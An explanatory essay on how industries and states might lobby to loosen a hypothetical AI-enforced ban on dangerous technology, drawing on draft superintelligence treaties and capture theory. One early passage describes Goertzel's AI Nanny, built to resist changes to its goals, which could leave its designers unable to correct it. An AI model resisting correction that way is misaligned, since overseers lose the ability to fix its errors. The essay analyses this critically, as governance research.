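# Regulatory capture and the loosening of AI-enforced technology bans

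## What an AI-enforced ban is, and who could loosen it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Most research on it concerns the regulators of industries such as railways, airlines, medicines and banks. The same problem could arise if an AI system enforced a ban on building some dangerous technology and a human body could amend the ban. No such arrangement exists yet. Firms and states that expected to profit from the technology could not break the ban, so they would have good reason to get it changed. They would be few, and each would have a great deal at stake. The public's interest in safety might be far larger in total, but each person's share of it would be small, and most people would never follow the details. The question is whether these firms and states are bound to win.

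No AI-enforced technology ban exists, and nobody has built an AI system that could enforce one. Any account of how such a ban would work is therefore hypothetical, and the evidence has to come from economic theory, studies of lobbying, the history of other regulated technologies, and what AI companies already do when legislators propose rules for them.

### The AI guardian

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described an early version of the enforcer in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. The system would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its designers would fix its goals in advance, and it would resist changes to them and any rapid growth in its own intelligence. It would help to end disease and scarcity, among other work, and prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to do that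 work. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was arbitrary, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. People would use the interval to work out how to build much more powerful AI well. In a later journal article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity until it's better understood?*, Goertzel (2012) also allowed for a permanent version that would prevent vastly superhuman AI from ever arriving.

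Such a system is attractive because it would supply the enforcement that legal bans lack. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) surveyed proposals for keeping every AI on Earth safe, rather than just a single one, and judged that a legal ban would be hard to enforce in a divided world without a powerful global government. They listed the AI Nanny among the alternatives.

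The study of capture needs only a narrower idea, that of an AI guardian, which is an AI system that reliably enforces a ban on building certain technologies. A guardian doesn't need a mandate to cure disease or a fixed term, but it does need somebody who can change its instructions. Goertzel's design makes little provision for this. His Nanny has a strong inhibition against altering its goals, although it also has an inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and a mandate to stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its goals. Goertzel considered the objection that designers who discovered a mistake might find that the system would not let them correct it, and conceded that he had no perfect answer.

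If no one can change the rules that an AI guardian enforces, no one can lobby to change them, but every error in them is also permanent. The obvious repair is an amendment body, meaning the people or states with authority to change the rules. However the guardian came about, an amendment body would make lobbying possible, but its membership would depend on the guardian's origin. Goertzel saw two routes. One party could install the guardian without anyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate to install it. In the first case, the amendment body might simply be whoever installed the guardian.

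### Why pressure moves from evasion to amendment

A would-be builder is a firm, state or group that would gain from making what the ban forbids. Under an ordinary ban, it can build in secret, move to a country outside the agreement, persuade inspectors to ignore violations, try to change the rule or, if it is a state, withdraw. For each option, it can weigh the chance of success, multiplied by the value of succeeding, against the money and effort it would take. A reliable guardian pushes the chance of success towards zero for every option except changing the rule, however much the builder spends. Because the guardian leaves the odds of a rule change as they were, a builder that keeps trying will put its effort into changing the rule.

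Total pressure to loosen the ban would not necessarily rise, because some builders who would have cheated if it were easy will not fund a long political campaign. But those who do may have more to gain. Permission to build is worth little when rivals are evading the ban anyway, whereas the first firm exempted from a ban that nobody can evade has no competitors.

The shift also changes what kind of capture is possible. In their introduction to the studies in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture to cover regulation "in law or application". They observe that in recent decades plausible cases have often been of the second kind, in which agencies applied their powers feebly or not at all. A guardian would prevent this, so builders would have to get the written rule changed. Carpenter and Moss think that loosening through elected institutions is less likely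 to count as capture than loosening by an agency acting on its own, because voters have had some chance to approve it. Changing the rule would also be more visible, provided that the change went through an open political process, but existing drafts suggest that many changes would not.

### Two draft amendment bodies

Some real bans have a formal way out, including the whaling moratorium, but two recent texts are closest to the case considered here. Both would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a separate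 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In both drafts, states rather than an AI would enforce the ban by tracking computer chips, inspecting data centres and imposing sanctions, with military force as a last resort. Both also try to keep states from leaving by requiring any state that withdraws to give twelve months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters. The drafts are useful here for their revision rules, which would matter just as much if an AI guardian replaced the inspectors.

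The two share central limits. Both measure an AI training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 are allowed only under supervision, and smaller runs are unrestricted. According to the treaty's commentary, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. When the ban began, there would therefore already be companies with the skills and customers for models it prohibits.

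Each text distinguishes formal amendment, which changes the rule itself and requires a demanding vote, from technical revision, which changes thresholds or definitions through an easier procedure.

| Change | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected | Initially the United States and China |
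| Technical revision, such as a higher training threshold | Majority of council members present and voting | The technical body decides, unless a council member vetoes |
| Exemption for runs above the ban line | Two thirds of the council | The technical body decides, unless a council member vetoes |
| Formal amendment | One third of parties to consider it, and no party against | Consensus of the council; other parties may only recommend |

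In the treaty draft, the two procedures differ greatly. Under *Article XIV*, one third of the parties must support even considering an amendment, and a single negative vote then defeats it. Under the other procedure, a change recommended by the Executive Council takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Even then, if the treaty had as many parties as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193, a would-be builder would have to make sure that no government objected, because one small state could block the change.

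A technical revision needs far less support. The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical staff, proposes a change, and Council members have 24 hours to seek consensus before voting. Ten of the fifteen members make a quorum, and a majority of those present and voting decides, so six votes can be enough, or eight if all fifteen vote. No state has a veto, not even the five permanent members. Elected members serve two years and half of their seats come up every year, so a lobby that fails one year can try to persuade a new set of governments the next.

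Suppose a group of firms wants to train at 10^25 FLOP. They could ask for an amendment to the article on training or for a higher threshold. Either would have the same practical result, but raising the threshold needs perhaps eight governments and a cooperative Director-General. The draft even makes a broad change easier than a narrow one, since raising the threshold for everyone needs a bare majority of the council, while exempting a particular kind of activity needs two thirds. The commentary defends the rigid amendment rule as protection against short-term pressure "to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". The rule does protect the provisions, but not the thresholds, which can be changed through the easier procedure.

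This route has some limits. A change that alters the purpose of an article counts as an amendment, so a party could argue that setting a very high threshold amounts to one, though the draft doesn't specify how high the threshold would have to be. The Director-General can also block a change, and replacing the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority.

The drafts also need an easy revision procedure so that someone can lower the thresholds quickly as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had earlier taken 2.7 × 10^25, and the ban would weaken even though its text had not changed. Both drafts restrict research on algorithms to slow this process, but neither assumes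 that it would stop entirely. A rule could make the thresholds easy to lower and hard to raise. Neither revision clause does this, although the commentary on the treaty suggests separate procedures for more and less consequential definitions.

Under the agreement proposed in the MIRI report, formal amendments need the consent of only two governments, and the other parties have no vote. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says that the council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus makes the agreement resilient to pressure for weaker limits, and it may be hard to get two rivals who distrust each other to make the same concession. But if builders in both countries won over their own governments, no third state could stop them. Technical revisions take effect unless the United States or China acts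 against them, so a builder who had persuaded the technical staff would only need both governments to do nothing. Either government could also veto tighter limits, which may be all a builder wants while algorithms improve.

Neither proposal is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues kept that statement in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

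### What counts as capture

Lobbying an amendment body is not the same as capturing it. Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too readily, often on no better ground than that an industry gained from a decision. They ask for three things before anyone makes the claim:

- a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that argument or evidence could show to be wrong;
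- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, taken with that intent, and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Motive alone does not meet the third requirement. Every would-be builder has a motive by definition, so if motive were enough, all of them would be guilty. If the threshold were raised to 10^25 FLOP, an investigator would first have to defend an estimate of the danger at that scale and explain why the public should not accept it. The council's vote would establish the shift. The investigator would then need evidence that builders had worked for the change and that the vote would probably have gone differently without them.

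Well-known cases of capture can fail this test. In the volume's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter describe a study of the Federal Radio Commission, the American regulator that refused in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers treated the refusal as a classic favour to existing stations. The study found no sign that the stations had used improper influence, and listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that the strict standard will miss some real capture, because influence often leaves no record. Failing the test therefore leaves the charge unproven but doesn't show that the regulator was independent.

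Capture also differs in direction. Corrosive capture makes rules weaker than the public interest warrants. Entry-barrier capture, which the economist George Stigler stressed in the 1970s, uses rules to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter believe that corrosive capture is now probably more common. It is also the main danger for a technology ban, though one decision can combine both kinds. For example, an exemption that only the largest laboratory can qualify for weakens the ban and shuts out that laboratory's rivals.

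An industry can influence regulators without money or threats. In what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, regulators come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that giving the industry what it wants serves the public. An AI ban would be exposed to this because Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict, and the technical body would presumably have to recruit many of its experts from the same small population. Carpenter and Moss, however, count a change in intellectual climate as capture only with proof of deliberate effort by the firms.

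Finally, weak capture makes regulation less useful than it could be, while strong capture makes it harmful on balance. Moss and Carpenter define capture as strong when B − K − C falls below a cutoff η, where B is the regulation's benefits, K is its costs, C is the welfare lost to capture, and η is the least net benefit that justifies keeping the policy. If B is 100, K is 30 and η is zero, capture that destroys 50 is weak because it leaves a net benefit of 20, and capture that destroys 80 is strong because it leaves a net loss of 10. From their reading of mostly American cases, they suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture is rare.

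That finding is reassuring for ordinary regulation, where a somewhat lax rule still prevents most of the harm, but it may not apply to a ban on something catastrophic. Nearly all the benefit of such a ban comes from preventing one event, and according to the commentary on the treaty, a superintelligence must not escape control even once. If a small change to a threshold let somebody build one, C would equal or exceed B, but if the same change led to nothing dangerous, C would be close to zero. The size of the edit is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss, and a regulator with a good average record could still fail to prevent the catastrophe.

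### Premature and justified loosening

Loosening is any change that permits more than before, whether repeal, an exemption, a higher threshold or a narrower definition. It is not always a failure, because most designs for a ban expect it. Goertzel's original Nanny gives up control after 200 years. Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The conditions they suggest for lifting it are a record of success over years in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Such advances in alignment would be new knowledge that justified loosening the ban.

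Premature loosening is loosening that the public would reject if it were well informed about the risk. Nobody can directly observe what a well-informed public would decide, so any application of this definition is open to challenge, as Carpenter and Moss say every account of the public interest must be. The definition does separate premature loosening from industry influence, which is easily confused with it. A company may lobby for, and profit from, an exemption for a medical model that independent tests have shown to be harmless. That loosening would not be premature, because an informed public would agree to it. A council might also relax the ban with no company involved, because its members fear that a rival state is already building in secret, a risk that Scher and colleagues expect leaders may one day have to weigh. If the fear were mistaken, the loosening could be premature without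 any regulatory capture.

Deciding whether to loosen a ban is hard when the people who know the technology best would also gain from loosening it. A builder who says the technology has become safe may be right, and may be the only party with the data to show it. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, finds that regulators of complex industries can appear to favour business even when they pursue the public interest, because they depend on business for specialised information. An amendment body that ignored builders' evidence would keep a ban after it had served its purpose, but one that accepted the evidence uncritically would be easy to mislead.

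The question of whether concentrated gains must win therefore concerns only premature loosening. Would-be builders have a concentrated interest, meaning a large stake held by a few, while the public has a diffuse interest, meaning a small stake held by very many. One could claim that the concentrated interest has an advantage, which might be large under some revision rules and small under others. A much stronger claim is that it must eventually win under any rules. If that were true, there would be little point in choosing between a majority of fifteen states and the consent of 193.

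## Theory: why a few builders may out-organise the public

The idea that concentrated interests have an advantage comes mainly from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a favourable law, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing to win it. A member deciding whether to help weighs all the money or effort they would contribute against their own share of the difference it would make. In a large group, that share is close to nothing, so people who care only about their own interests will not contribute, even though all of them would be better off if everyone did. This is free riding, or leaving others to provide a benefit that one will share anyway.

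Small groups have less of this trouble. A member who would gain more than the entire campaign costs will pay for it even if nobody else helps, and in a group of five or ten everyone can see who has not paid. Olson argued that large groups organise only if they can force people to contribute, as governments do through taxes, or if they offer something useful to members alone, such as insurance. A would-be builder could therefore act on its own, while the defenders of a ban would need public money, rich donors or people who act from conviction. The builder has the easier task, and putting numbers on the two sides helps show how much easier.

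### A contest with numbers

Suppose one would-be builder would gain $100 billion if an amendment body loosened a ban, while a billion people would each bear an expected loss of $1,000, or $1 trillion in all. An expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a $1,000 expected loss could be a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million. The public's total expected loss would be ten times the builder's gain.

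The economist Gordon Tullock modelled such struggles as a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the builder spends x and the public spends y, the builder wins with probability x/(x + y). If the builder wins, it gains G and the public loses L. The builder keeps spending until one more dollar would raise its expected gain by only a dollar, which happens when G·y/(x + y)² = 1. The public stops when L·x/(x + y)² = 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives x/y = G/L. The two sides therefore spend in proportion to their stakes, and the builder's chance of winning is G/(G + L).

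If the whole public joins the campaign, that chance is 100/1,100, or about 9%. If only one person in a hundred joins, the public's organised stake is $10 billion and the builder's chance rises to 100/110, or about 91%.

In the last case, the one Olson worried about, nobody pools anything. Kyung Hwan Baik showed in 1993 that when the members of a group share the prize in a contest of this kind but choose their contributions separately, only those with the most at stake contribute, and together they spend no more than one of them would have spent alone. Since every stake here is $1,000, a billion people together spend only as much as a single person with $1,000 to lose.

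| How the public acts | Stake behind its effort | Builder spends | Public spends | Builder's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one | $1 trillion | $8.3 billion | $83 billion | 9% |
| One person in a hundred joins | $10 billion | $8.3 billion | $0.8 billion | 91% |
| Nobody pools | $1,000 | About $1,000 | A thousandth of a cent | 99.999999% |

Real lobbying budgets are far smaller than those in the first two rows, so the ratios matter more than the amounts. The builder spends the same in both rows, so the difference in its chances comes entirely from the opposition.

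When the public acts as one, each person pays about $83, which cuts their expected loss from almost the full $1,000 to about $91. Everyone is much better off, but nobody has a selfish reason to pay. If everyone else has paid, one more person's $83 lowers the builder's chance of success by less than one in ten billion, which reduces that person's own expected loss by less than a hundred-thousandth of a cent.

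These results depend on strong assumptions. Both sides know the stakes, spend once and at the same time, and can spend as much as they want. A dollar buys the same influence for either side. If luck counts for more, so that each side's chance of winning depends on the square root of its spending, the 9% and 91% become 24% and 76%.

The most important assumption is that nobody gives out of conviction. If everyone donated a dollar regardless of self-interest, the builder's best reply would be to spend $9 billion, and it would still win 90% of the time. At $10 a person its chance of winning would be 68%, and at $100 a person it would have no reason to spend anything. Public-spirited donations can therefore decide the contest if they are moderate rather than token.

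Governments can also pool their citizens' stakes without asking for donations. They can tax people to pay for safety research and inspectors, and an amendment body made up of states already acts on behalf of millions. If its members faithfully represented their citizens, the result would be close to the first row. But citizens would then free ride on each other's supervision of those members, because no citizen gains much from checking how a delegate voted on a training threshold.

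Amendment rules also matter. Suppose a demanding vote requirement makes blocking a change so much easier than passing one that a dollar of defence counts for as much as ten dollars of attack. The builder's chance becomes G/(G + 10L). Against the $10 billion group, that is 50% instead of 91%. If nobody pools, however, the rule makes almost no difference, because it only multiplies existing opposition, and ten times $1,000 is still trivial beside $100 billion.

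### Builders free ride too

When several firms would gain from a repeal, they can free ride on each other. Suppose the $100 billion stake is split equally among ten firms, which seek a general repeal against the organised group with $10 billion at stake. If the firms pool their efforts, they win 91% of the time, as before. If each waits for the others to pay, Baik's result applies to them too. The industry then spends only what one firm with $10 billion at stake would spend, and its chance of winning falls to 50%. Against a united public, that chance would be about 1%.

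Ten firms can overcome free riding more easily than a billion people can, through a trade association or a private agreement to share the costs. Each firm could also lobby alone for an exemption that benefits only itself. This may be worth much more than a tenth of a general repeal, because the firm would have no competitors. If the exemption were worth $40 billion, the firm would have an 80% chance of winning it against the same $10 billion opposition. The advantage comes entirely from the lack of competitors, since an exemption worth only $10 billion would have a 50% chance, no better than repeal when the firms free ride on each other.

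Builders would therefore often find it easier to campaign for a narrow exemption than for the repeal of a ban. But if one builder is enough to cause a catastrophe, the public could have almost as much to lose from an exemption as from repeal. Rival firms might oppose an exemption that left them out. They might also demand the same exemption for themselves, and the request would then start to resemble one for repeal.

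### Regulation as something industries acquire

Olson wrote about groups in general, and Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) applied similar reasoning to regulators. An industry that controls some of the state's power to compel people can use it to raise profits. In Stigler's account, the industry gets this control from political parties, which need votes and resources, in return for campaign contributions, fundraising, jobs for party workers and efforts to win over voters. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit.

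The public competes poorly in this market. People vote only occasionally and on many issues at once, so they have little reason to study any single policy. A legislator who denies ten large industries their favours makes ten determined opponents. The voters spared a small cost by each refusal may not notice, and Stigler thought nobody could stay in office on their support alone.

This suggests that a builder trying to loosen a ban would look for members of the amendment body that need something it can provide, such as a country that holds one of the council's elected seats and needs investment. The builder would not need to persuade the world that the technology was safe.

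Stigler did, however, believe that democratic politics enacts all the strong preferences of majorities and many of those of minorities, while ignoring weaker ones. His main examples of weaker preferences concerned small losses, such as the higher petrol prices that Americans paid because of quotas on imported oil. Fear of a disaster could create a strong preference, if people believed in the danger and thought about it. The strength of that preference therefore depends largely on salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to the issue. By this reasoning, a ban is safest when people are frightened and becomes easier to loosen as their attention moves elsewhere, even if the danger has not changed.

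Stigler also allowed for organised opponents. He studied when American states began to license various occupations, which he saw as a way for existing practitioners to exclude newcomers. Occupations that served the general public met little resistance. Veterinarians served mainly livestock farmers, and states with more livestock began to license them later. A technology ban might likewise last longer if loosening it would hurt a compact group, such as insurers who would have to pay for accidents or firms selling permitted alternatives. In the contest above, a single company with $100 billion to lose would do more to defend the ban than a billion people who did not pool their efforts.

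### Politicians who balance both sides

In a strict reading of Stigler, one group takes everything. Sam Peltzman revised this in 1976. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Peltzman assumed regulators want political support from both industry and consumers. Regulators give an industry favours only until another would lose them as much support as it gained, so neither side gets all it wants.

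A simple model illustrates what this means for a ban. Let t measure how far politicians loosen it, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete repeal. Suppose that they gain a(2t − t²) in support from builders, so the first concessions earn the most, and lose ct² to public anger, so small concessions go almost unnoticed. The politicians do best by choosing t = a/(a + c). If the public's anger has nine times the weight of the builders' support (c = 9a), they choose t = 0.1, so even a strong public keeps the ban only mostly intact.

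This would be a tolerable compromise for an ordinary regulation, but if a technology needs to escape only once, the first tenth might contain most of the danger. The conclusion depends, though, on small concessions going unnoticed. If politicians lost a fixed amount of support for any change, however slight, then in the same example a loss of just over a tenth of what builders would give for full repeal would be enough to make politicians leave the ban alone. Peltzman's approach therefore supports writing rules so that even the smallest change is conspicuous. A change to a numerical threshold in a technical annex is not conspicuous unless somebody publicises every revision.

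The balance can also move without any new lobbying. As permission to build becomes more valuable, *a* rises and politicians loosen the ban further. A frightening accident has the opposite effect because it raises *c*.

In Gary Becker's 1983 model, groups compete by applying political pressure, and each has some skill at turning money and time into influence. The more wasteful a policy is, the harder its losers push back. A policy that takes $100 from one group and gives $95 to another wastes $5, while one that takes $1,000 to deliver $100 wastes $900. The second policy costs the losers far more for each dollar the winners gain, so the losers have more reason to fight it. Very harmful favours should therefore be harder to win than mildly harmful ones.

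This is the part of the economic theory of regulation most favourable to a ban. Premature loosening would be extremely wasteful, so it ought to provoke strong resistance. By Becker's reasoning, loosening would be justified if the technology had become safe, because keeping the ban would then be wasteful, and everyone deprived of the technology's benefits would have reason to press for change.

The effect works only through people who know what they stand to lose and can act on it. In the contest above, a loosening that wastes $900 billion meets overwhelming resistance when the public is united and almost none when it isn't. Becker's argument is therefore much stronger for losses that fall on organised groups now than for a small chance of disaster spread over everyone, including people not yet born.

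A group may also prefer a wasteful policy because it preserves the group's own power. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, uses farm subsidies as its example. Support for crop prices keeps more people in farming than a cash payment would, so more farmers remain to demand help in future. For the same reason, a would-be builder might prefer an exemption that employed thousands of people in many countries to one that was cheaper and easier to contain.

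### Officials who hide what they know

In Becker's model, groups respond to the harm a policy does. With a new technology, the public may not know how harmful loosening a ban would be, and the officials who do know can keep quiet. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) analyses such a regulator.

In their model, a legislature wants to regulate a firm but cannot observe how efficient the firm is. An agency sometimes finds out. If it reports that the firm could work more cheaply, the legislature can reduce the firm's profits. If the agency conceals the finding, the firm keeps those profits, so it is willing to share some of them with the officials. It may offer them a well-paid job in a few years instead of cash. The legislature can reward officials for reporting what they find, but the reward has to be at least as attractive as what the firm can offer.

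A cheaper remedy is to reduce what the firm gains from the regulator's silence. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the way to respond to the threat of capture is to reduce interest groups' stakes in regulation. The legislature does this with contracts that let a firm keep less of any saving it makes. The firm then has less reason to work efficiently, which society accepts in exchange for a more honest regulator.

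An amendment body would face the same problem if its technical staff tested systems that builders wanted it to permit. If a test revealed a hazard, a builder with $100 billion at stake could offer the staff far more than any public employer could. A 90% tax on profits from newly permitted technology would reduce that stake to $10 billion and cut the builder's chance of success against the organised group from 91% to 50%. The amendment body could go further and give any permitted work to a public laboratory that could not keep the profits. Either measure would also discourage people from developing safe and useful versions of the technology.

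Laffont and Tirole also find that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation. They measure inefficiency by how much the industry knows that the legislature does not. In their account, a group's influence depends on whether officials can help it by staying silent, not simply on whether it is willing to pay the most. The burden of proof in a ban is therefore very important. An official who suppresses a finding of danger helps builders much less if they must produce positive evidence of safety before anything changes than if changes go through unless someone objects. Technical revisions in Scher and colleagues' agreement go through by default, so silence would favour the builder.

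### When a licensed builder defends the ban

None of this theory was about bans on dangerous technologies, and Stigler's prediction partly contradicts the idea that an industry would push to loosen them. He proposed that every industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of new competitors, rather than seek freedom from regulation. Industries would usually prefer this even to cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract newcomers who claimed a share. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed a single new main-route carrier since its creation in 1938.

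A complete ban shuts out every builder, so none of them profits from it. Once the amendment body licenses one builder, the ban protects that firm from competition, and a reliable AI guardian would make the ban a better barrier to entry than any airline ever had. Suppose the licence is worth $40 billion while the firm is alone and $10 billion if nine others may enter. The firm would then have good reason to oppose further loosening, which would cost it $30 billion. If the nine did not pool their efforts, their chance of getting in would be 50% against the public's $10 billion group and 25% against the licensed firm.

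The first builder to win an exemption could thus go from being the ban's most determined opponent to being its richest defender. But it would share only some of the public's aims. It would oppose licences for others while seeking fewer inspections and higher limits for itself, which combines entry-barrier capture with corrosive capture. And if the main risk came from anyone building the technology at all, the damage would be done before the builder began defending the ban.

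The licence might not stay exclusive either. Stigler noticed that politics tends to favour an industry's smaller firms, because they have votes and representatives too. Under the American oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Governments that had licensed one laboratory could expect others to demand licences too, especially firms in countries whose votes those governments needed.

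An alliance between safety campaigners and a protected firm would be an example of what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South in the early 20th century, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought the sales immoral. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, quietly supported the same laws because they closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could accept the bootleggers' support while defending the laws on the Baptists' moral grounds. Susan Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, discusses the idea in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. She suggests it may explain why Amazon and other large companies support a higher federal minimum wage, which would hurt their smaller competitors more than it would hurt them.

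Yandle's idea explains how money and moral argument can strengthen each other, and it applies to both supporters and opponents of a ban. Those who wanted a ban loosened could also find Baptists. Patients hoping for a cure, scientists who believed the risk had passed, and officials worried about a rival state could all argue sincerely for an exemption that a builder wanted for profit. The builder would benefit from staying in the background and paying their travel expenses. Some AI companies already support rules on their own industry, and whether they act from conviction or self-interest should be judged from their lobbying record.

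The combination also makes capture harder to identify. Carpenter and Moss require evidence that the industry's action plausibly caused a change in policy. If sincere campaigners could have won the exemption by themselves, the builder's contribution would be weak evidence of capture.

### The case against an iron law

Later scholars accept that industries try to influence their regulators, but many deny that industries succeed as regularly as Stigler's best-known sentence implies. *Capturing Regulatory Reality* (Carrigan and Coglianese, 2016) says that Stigler suggested almost an "iron law of business control" and that no such law exists. Companies often fight costly regulations and lose. During the 1970s the United States adopted many consumer and environmental rules that industry had opposed and that Stigler's theory gave little reason to expect.

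Stigler's evidence was also thin. In one test, he found that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks. These factors accounted for about half the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese relay the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's rival explanation that states with long rail journeys may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people. A regulator who cared only about safety might then have set the same limits. Stigler described the results of his licensing study as "not robust", and more than half of its estimates were not statistically significant.

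Cass Sunstein, who later held Dudley's White House post, goes further in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues and calls Stigler's generalisation false. He lists rules he worked on, including one that required rear-view cameras in new cars. The companies strenuously opposed it, and officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. In his experience, regulators adopt rules because they believe the rules will do good. Sunstein is judging his own work, and he accepts that officials can absorb an industry's beliefs without noticing. But it is hard to see how an industry could have acquired a rule that it fought and had to pay for.

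The political scientist James Q. Wilson described how the public can win. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits were concentrated or spread out. When a policy benefits a few people and spreads its costs thinly over many, the beneficiaries usually get their way with little opposition, which Wilson called client politics. If the costs instead fall heavily on a few and many people each gain a little, somebody must act for the many, a role Wilson gave to "policy entrepreneurs". Ralph Nader is the standard example. His campaign against dangerous cars helped to bring about federal safety standards in 1966, although car buyers had no organisation to match the manufacturers'. An entrepreneur uses a scandal or disaster to win public attention, and is rewarded with fame, office or the satisfaction of being right.

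Enacting a technology ban would almost certainly take this kind of politics, since builders would bear the cost and everyone would share the protection. The existence of a ban would therefore be evidence that the diffuse interest had won once. Loosening a ban, however, belongs under client politics. An entrepreneur gets little credit for preventing a revision that the public has not heard of, and the scandal that secured the ban may be decades old. Wilson's account explains better how the public could obtain a ban than how it could keep one.

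Steven Croley's *Regulation and Public Interests* (2008) deals more directly with officials under pressure. He examined American agencies that adopted rules in the 1990s on air pollution, tobacco and the protection of national forests against the wishes of powerful industries. Croley argued that administrative procedure helped them, because an agency that must publish its proposal, answer comments and defend its reasons in court can build a case that lobbyists find hard to defeat in private. His cases show that resistance is possible, but not how common it is. Nor did the agencies' rules always survive. The Supreme Court struck down the tobacco rule in 2000, and regulators had to wait until 2009 for new legislation.

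Gunnar Trumbull disputes Olson's premise in *Strength in Numbers* (2012). He argues that organisation matters less than legitimacy, meaning whether people accept that a group speaks for something beyond its own advantage. Large, scattered groups can establish legitimacy more easily than a few firms with obvious profits at stake. He concludes from histories of consumer credit, medicines, retailing and farming in several countries that weak interests often win by allying themselves with officials or with part of an industry. A would-be builder would face the suspicion Trumbull describes, which gives it another reason to look for Baptists. But weak interests that win through alliances depend on their allies' power, so their strength is less independent than his title suggests.

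### Why the truckers lost

The hardest case for Stigler's theory came soon after he published it. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States removed many of the controls that had kept new competitors out of airlines and trucking. Stigler had used these controls as examples, and the concentrated interests that benefited from them lost.

In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman recalls working for President Nixon's economic advisers in 1970 and 1971 on a plan to let railways and trucking firms compete more freely. The truckers and their union, the Teamsters, lobbied hard against it. The railways and the companies that paid to ship goods stood to gain, but did not actively lobby for it. Gerald Ford, then leader of the Republican minority in the House of Representatives, told the officials to abandon the plan because most members of the House had truckers and a Teamsters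 branch in their districts, and they did. When Ford was president a few years later, he asked his advisers to make the same reform their highest priority. Within five years Congress had enacted every item on the 1971 agenda.

Peltzman argues that this happened because the existing system had become too expensive. Inflation was high, so politicians wanted to point to an industry where prices were falling. The government had taken over a bankrupt railway, the Penn Central, and was paying billions of dollars to cover its losses. Other people supplied the organisation that consumers lacked. Dudley describes how Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on airline regulation with the help of a young law professor, Stephen Breyer, while researchers at think tanks publicised the economists' findings. Kennedy fits Wilson's description of a policy entrepreneur well.

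This history refutes the claim that concentrated interests must win, but it offers limited reassurance about a ban. The truckers were a concentrated group defending existing rules, whereas a ban's defenders would be diffuse. The reform also loosened rules even though some of the firms that would gain had barely asked for it. If a recession or a military rivalry made a technology ban look burdensome, politicians might drop it for reasons of their own, and the ban could be loosened prematurely without any capture.

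### What Stigler's defenders reply

One reply is that Stigler allowed for exceptions. He wrote that not every large industry can get what it wants, and that other industries can defend themselves. Carrigan and Coglianese think it unfair to hold him to his boldest sentence, since his own tests treated influence as a matter of degree. Coglianese adds, in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler’s Economic Theory of Regulation*, that Congress has passed very little environmental legislation since a burst of it in the 1970s. The public's victories may depend on rare periods of public attention, while industry's influence continues in between.

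Another reply is that the later models can explain the deregulation. If regulation has become so wasteful that even the protected firms gain little from it, they have less reason to defend it and everyone else has more reason to attack it. The railways' protected profits had disappeared by 1971, which fits both Becker's model and Peltzman's balancing politician. But a theory that can explain both the survival and the removal of the same rules predicts little unless somebody measures the stakes beforehand. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, had already called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising, while pointing to significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence.

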